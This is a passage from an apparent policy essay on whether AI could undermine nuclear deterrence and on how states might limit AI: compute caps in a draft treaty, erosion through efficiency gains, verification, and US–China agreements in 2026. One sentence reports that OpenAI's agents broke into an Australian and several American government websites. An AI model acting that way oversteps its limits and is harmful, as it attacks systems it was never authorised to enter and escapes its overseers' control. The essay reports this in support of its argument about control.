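The attacker would also have to find nearly everything at once. If an opponent has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each one. A single surviving American submarine, with 20 missiles carrying four or five warheads each, could still deliver 80 to 100 warheads. These odds assume that the ten searches succeed or fail independently. A breakthrough that revealed one submarine might reveal them all, which would greatly improve the attacker's odds.

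An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems very quickly, and AI could also help attackers hack those systems. But states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters of instruction from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the Dead Hand, to pass on a launch order. An attacker would have to defeat arrangements like these without knowing exactly how they work. However, allowing a launch without the country's leaders also creates a risk of launching by mistake.

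*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. It also suggests that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Nobody can rule out a method that hasn't been thought of yet, but seawater would limit a superintelligence as it limits everyone else, and its opponent might have a similar system working on the defence.

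Anyone claiming that AI could disarm a nuclear power would need evidence that a navy could follow all of an opponent's submarines for weeks while their crews tried to escape, with weapons close enough to strike every one within minutes. A better detector would not be enough to show this. They would also need similar evidence for mobile launchers and command systems. The attack would have to work against all these targets together, and the attacker could practise only parts of it beforehand.

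Doubters would need to show that hiding will stay easier than finding as both sides get better AI. The example of submarines on patrol supports their case, because seawater makes them hard to detect. Submarines leaving port, launchers on roads and software in command systems lack that protection, so for these the doubters' case depends on each new countermeasure arriving in time.

Governments may have to judge without good evidence from either side. A navy that learned to track its opponent's submarines would keep this secret so that the opponent didn't change how it operated them. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation in their nuclear forces.

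## What a missing ceiling would mean for agreements on AI

A government that fears AI could one day disarm it has a reason to want limits on AI, but the same fear gives it a reason to stay ahead. One argument concludes that rival governments will always choose to stay ahead:

1. The superpowers could agree to limit nuclear weapons because having more of them had stopped paying.
2. More capable AI keeps paying.
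3. So there is no level of AI at which rivals would agree to stop.

Sceptics of AI arms control make parts of this argument. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI "is a better one". Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks neither the United States nor China would accept limits on the race to superintelligence while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several companies are also pursuing it.

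### Weak points in the argument

The claim about nuclear weapons is only partly true. Extra yield stopped adding military value, but extra warheads and better accuracy remained useful against an opponent's missiles. States also limited battleships and intermediate-range missiles while both were still improving, and New START lapsed even though the weapons it covered had largely stopped improving.

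The superpowers may have begun to negotiate for other reasons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that each side kept looking for an advantage, and that the resulting instability began the era of arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and others argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. On both accounts, the two governments negotiated because competition had become dangerous. That could happen with AI whether or not it has a ceiling, although Boudreaux doubts that the major powers yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

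The claim that more capable AI keeps adding military advantage is stronger, but it has exceptions. Faster planning can shorten an attack only so much, because weapons still take time to fly to their targets, and seawater limits how well submarines can be detected. These limits would probably not end the competition, because companies would keep improving AI for their civilian customers. Nobody had a similar commercial reason to build a bigger hydrogen bomb once armed forces had lost interest in one.

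A more serious objection is that AI benefits its owner only if the owner can control it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, and that other laboratories have had similar incidents. If control doesn't improve along with capability, a more powerful model could eventually become a liability to the state that owns it.

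Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would not follow. A government can accept a limit even if it thinks more AI would be useful. It only has to prefer both sides stopping to both continuing, and to believe that the other side will stop. The naval powers made that choice about battleships in 1922.

### Whether a race defeats its own aim

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments should prefer mutual restraint. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The state that won the race would own a system capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces, and would have built it too quickly to be sure of controlling it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have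 enormous power over their own country.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Many people assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A small example shows the difference. Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers being better:

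| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better if p is above one half, so inspections can prevent a race by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

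Now suppose the government would rather win alone than have both sides hold back, so winning alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2p and racing 2 + 2p. Racing is better by one point however much the government trusts its rival, so trust alone won't stop it from racing.

The dispute is therefore largely about whether a government would want to win alone. Katzke and Futerman's answer depends on the assumption, which they don't show to be true, that governments are well informed and care mainly about survival. A government that is sure it can control its own superintelligence will probably rank winning alone first, not second as they do. Their argument is also weaker for a government that expects AI to bring only gradual advantages, because such a government has less to fear from a race.

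Dan Hendrycks and others have proposed relying on the fear of attack instead of a treaty. As Hatz describes their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would hold back from seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. This would be a tacitly agreed ceiling at an unstated level, so each government would have to guess how advanced its AI could become before someone attacked it. Karl Mueller, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, adds that cyberattacks and sabotage are hard to deter because the victim may not know who carried them out.

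### A draft treaty with a numerical cap

States can set a ceiling where no natural one exists, as the naval powers did when they limited battleships to 35,000 tons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows what such a ceiling might look like for AI. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

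The draft limits training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it in advance and hands over the training code; inspectors may monitor, pause or refuse it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Forbidden |

The main cap is slightly above the 6 × 10²³ FLOP that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022 and about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Training any model that already existed when the treaty began would count as further training, so the lower cap would apply to all of today's models. Both caps apply to a single run, so inspectors would have to decide how to count successive runs on the same model that each stay just below the limit.

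The draft also limits hardware. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared building monitored by a new International Superintelligence Agency. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, 73 days to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. Real training runs are much less efficient and would take longer. The hardware limit therefore protects the main cap well, since the owner of a small hidden cluster would need years to exceed it, but it gives less protection to the lower cap, which the same owner could exceed in months.

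A council of 15 countries would run the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, so the other members could outvote the United States and China together. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, compared with 18 inspections a year under New START.

The enforcement clause is much harsher than those of past arms control treaties. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb that country's AI facilities, even if the country had never signed. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

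The drafters think superintelligence is about as dangerous as a nuclear war, and these terms make sense only to someone who agrees. The terms would also create a danger that Katzke and Futerman attribute to racing, an attack on a nuclear power's data centres. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but a government might break that promise while another country was bombing it.

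### How better methods erode a fixed cap

A cap of 35,000 tons allowed roughly the same size of ship in 1936 as in 1922. A cap on compute permits more every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, then after t years:

capability the cap permits, measured in today's compute = cap × g^t

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
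|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Over three years, gains in that range would multiply what the cap permits by about 3 to 1,000. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much after three years as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP does now. The largest runs of 2026 may have used 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer who stayed within the cap would match them in seven to eight years if efficiency tripled each year, and in less than five if it grew sixfold each year.

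Some of this erosion has already happened. A training run at the drafters' cap could now do about four times as much as GPT-4's training did if methods have improved threefold a year since 2022, or about a quarter as much if small runs have gained only 1.5-fold a year. The cap would therefore not necessarily return AI to its 2022 level.

The reporting threshold, set at a hundredth of the main cap, would also weaken over time. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer could match the results of today's largest permitted run after 4.2 years without having to report it. At sixfold a year, this would take 2.6 years.

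To hold capability steady, the agency would have to keep lowering the cap. After three years, the cap would be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP if it were divided by three each year, and 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP if it were divided by six. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could reach the lower figure in under four days, so the agency would also have to lower its hardware limit, and inspectors would have to monitor far more owners.

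Erosion might be slower than this under a treaty. Some better methods seem to help mainly in very large training runs, so a cap on compute would also limit their benefits. Researchers would have fewer chances to test new ideas at scale, but they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

The drafters expected this problem. Under their treaty the agency's head could change the caps immediately for 30 days, after which a majority of the council would have to approve the change. The agency would also test models trained within the caps to see whether the caps were still low enough. This is better than a fixed number, but every revision would require a new negotiation, and some members would have money invested in the models they were voting to forbid.

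Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verification, points out that reasoning models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer. A cap on training compute does not limit these gains.

### Limits on research, uses and pace

The draft treaty tries to prevent erosion by restricting the research that could cause it. The restrictions cover better methods for creating advanced models, ways of training on scattered or ordinary computers, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. A division of the agency would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. It could interview researchers, track where they work and live, and place auditors in organisations that do similar work.

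Such a ban may be more workable than it sounds, because few people can do the most advanced work. The drafters cite an estimate by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to develop a leading model. But an idea is much easier to hide and copy than a data centre. Hatz describes how Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project, which had stricter security than any AI company is likely to accept. American law is also uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a ban violates free speech.

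A limit on uses would let development continue. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) recommends that states restrict the most destabilising uses of new technologies and not try to stop the technologies themselves. She works at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. States could, for example, promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems, because a government that thought it was losing control of its weapons might fire them early. They could also promise to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as the United States did in a declaration of February 2023.

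Péczeli thinks informal promises suit AI better than treaties because governments can make them quickly and adapt them as the technology changes. She also concludes from the Washington naval conference that arms control often confirms decisions governments have already made. The easiest promises to get would therefore be about things states have already decided not to do.

This avoids the need to find a stopping point, because nobody has to stop. But it does little to reassure a government that fears its rival's models will become decisive. Promises about use are also hard to check and easy to break, as the bombing of cities in 1940 showed. Péczeli accepts that a promise not to attack command systems could not easily be verified, but suggests that the threat of a response in kind would encourage states to keep it.

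Limiting the pace of development is a compromise between stopping and continuing. According to Ferguson, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a pause in AI development because its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

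A pace limit would also have to account for better methods. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Halving the pace would mean spreading that growth over two years, so effective compute could grow by a factor of only √13.5, or about 3.7, each year. With methods still improving threefold, training compute could grow by only about 22 per cent a year. If methods instead improved sixfold a year, the largest permitted run would have to shrink by about 13 per cent a year to halve the pace.

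Rivals may agree more readily to slow down than to stop at a final level, because slowing down doesn't require either side to give up anything for good. But a country that is behind may see an equal pace as a way to keep it behind. Hatz reports that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so it would benefit from a rule that kept developers in their present order.

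Experts also disagree about whether a slower AI race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments are unsure how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Inspections could reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but only if governments allow them.

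### Whether anyone could check

Dodge and Hochberg think governments have made a basic mistake in treating AI as something they can count and limit. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement, while American courts would make American companies comply. They think the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing.

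Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. According to a disclosure in the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing the argument about counting, and the section's ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the two authors. The section is therefore not purely the work of two experts, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

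Dodge and Hochberg's point about counting is a good objection to limits on use but a weaker one to limits on training compute, because a cap on training applies whatever the model is for. Their own policy of export controls also depends on tracking chips, and they describe how badly that has gone. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted NVIDIA chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can't track chips well enough for a treaty, restricted chips will get past export controls too. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls at least don't need China's consent.

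Ferguson objects that software and training data are easy to hide or falsify, so reliable verification is nearly impossible. Inspections would also give each side a chance to spy on the other's most valuable systems. Ferguson has a large financial interest in the growth of AI. He states at the end of his article that he is a partner in several AI investment funds and owns shares in Microsoft, NVIDIA and many AI start-ups.

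Much of Ferguson's evidence concerns drones, whose parts and software are already widespread. It applies less to the most advanced models, which developers train in enormous data centres. Ferguson himself expects military power to depend on such data centres and on investment comparable to the superpowers' spending on nuclear weapons. A project of that size would be much harder for a country to hide than a copy of a model.

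Daley takes a middle position. A large training run is visible because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and months of coordination. But inspecting a data centre could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings are used for secret military work. Better AI increases this risk because it lets analysts infer more from the same records. A government that fears spying will therefore share less, and its rival will become more suspicious and ask for more, so better monitoring can make agreement harder.

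He finds a precedent in the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not the result of a measurement. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

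Daley proposes something more modest than a cap. The United States and China would tell each other about every training run above an agreed size and allow some monitoring, but both could keep developing AI. The proposal doesn't depend on AI having a development ceiling. It would reduce the risk of surprise, and both countries might want that if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that thought its lead would be decisive would have little reason to give warning. The warning would also have to come during training, because a country can copy a finished model within hours.

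He wants monitoring systems that show whether a country has complied and reveal almost nothing else, but he admits nobody knows whether they would work against a determined state. Scientists could start testing them before governments negotiate, as they did with monitoring for the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic in their chapter of the Kreps collection. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI often look the same and are deeply embedded in the economy. Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory but reach the opposite conclusion, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government project, but AI has not developed that way so far, since the companies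 with the most advanced models sell them to the public.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to escape the dead zone. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on different hardware or adding a watermark that others could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to large markets. It is less clear why armed forces would want to make their AI easier to recognise.

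Under the INF Treaty, inspectors told banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones that looked identical from the outside by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument can show what harm an AI model might cause. For now, inspectors could measure how much computing went into a model far more confidently than what the model can do.

### Where governments stand

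The agreements that the United States and China reached in autumn 2026 cover dialogue and the use of AI, but they don't limit how capable it may become. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue that was to meet by November. They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, for all AI.

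US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they would keep competing. The incident channel resembles Daley's idea of mutual warning, but a country would use it after something went wrong, not before a large training run.

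Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent more fully, as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". That wording would allow autonomy in smaller actions, such as a drone choosing its own target. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The agreement is the kind of informal limit on use that Péczeli recommends, and it has the weaknesses she describes.

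The United States and China disagree about broader rules for AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write the rules in China's favor. Veja reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI.

At home, the Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and accept an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord. But the administration has also acted against particular models. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release,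 according to Dodge and Hochberg.

Washington's chip policy is closer to what Dodge and Hochberg want. Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The meeting produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two presidents are due to meet next in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
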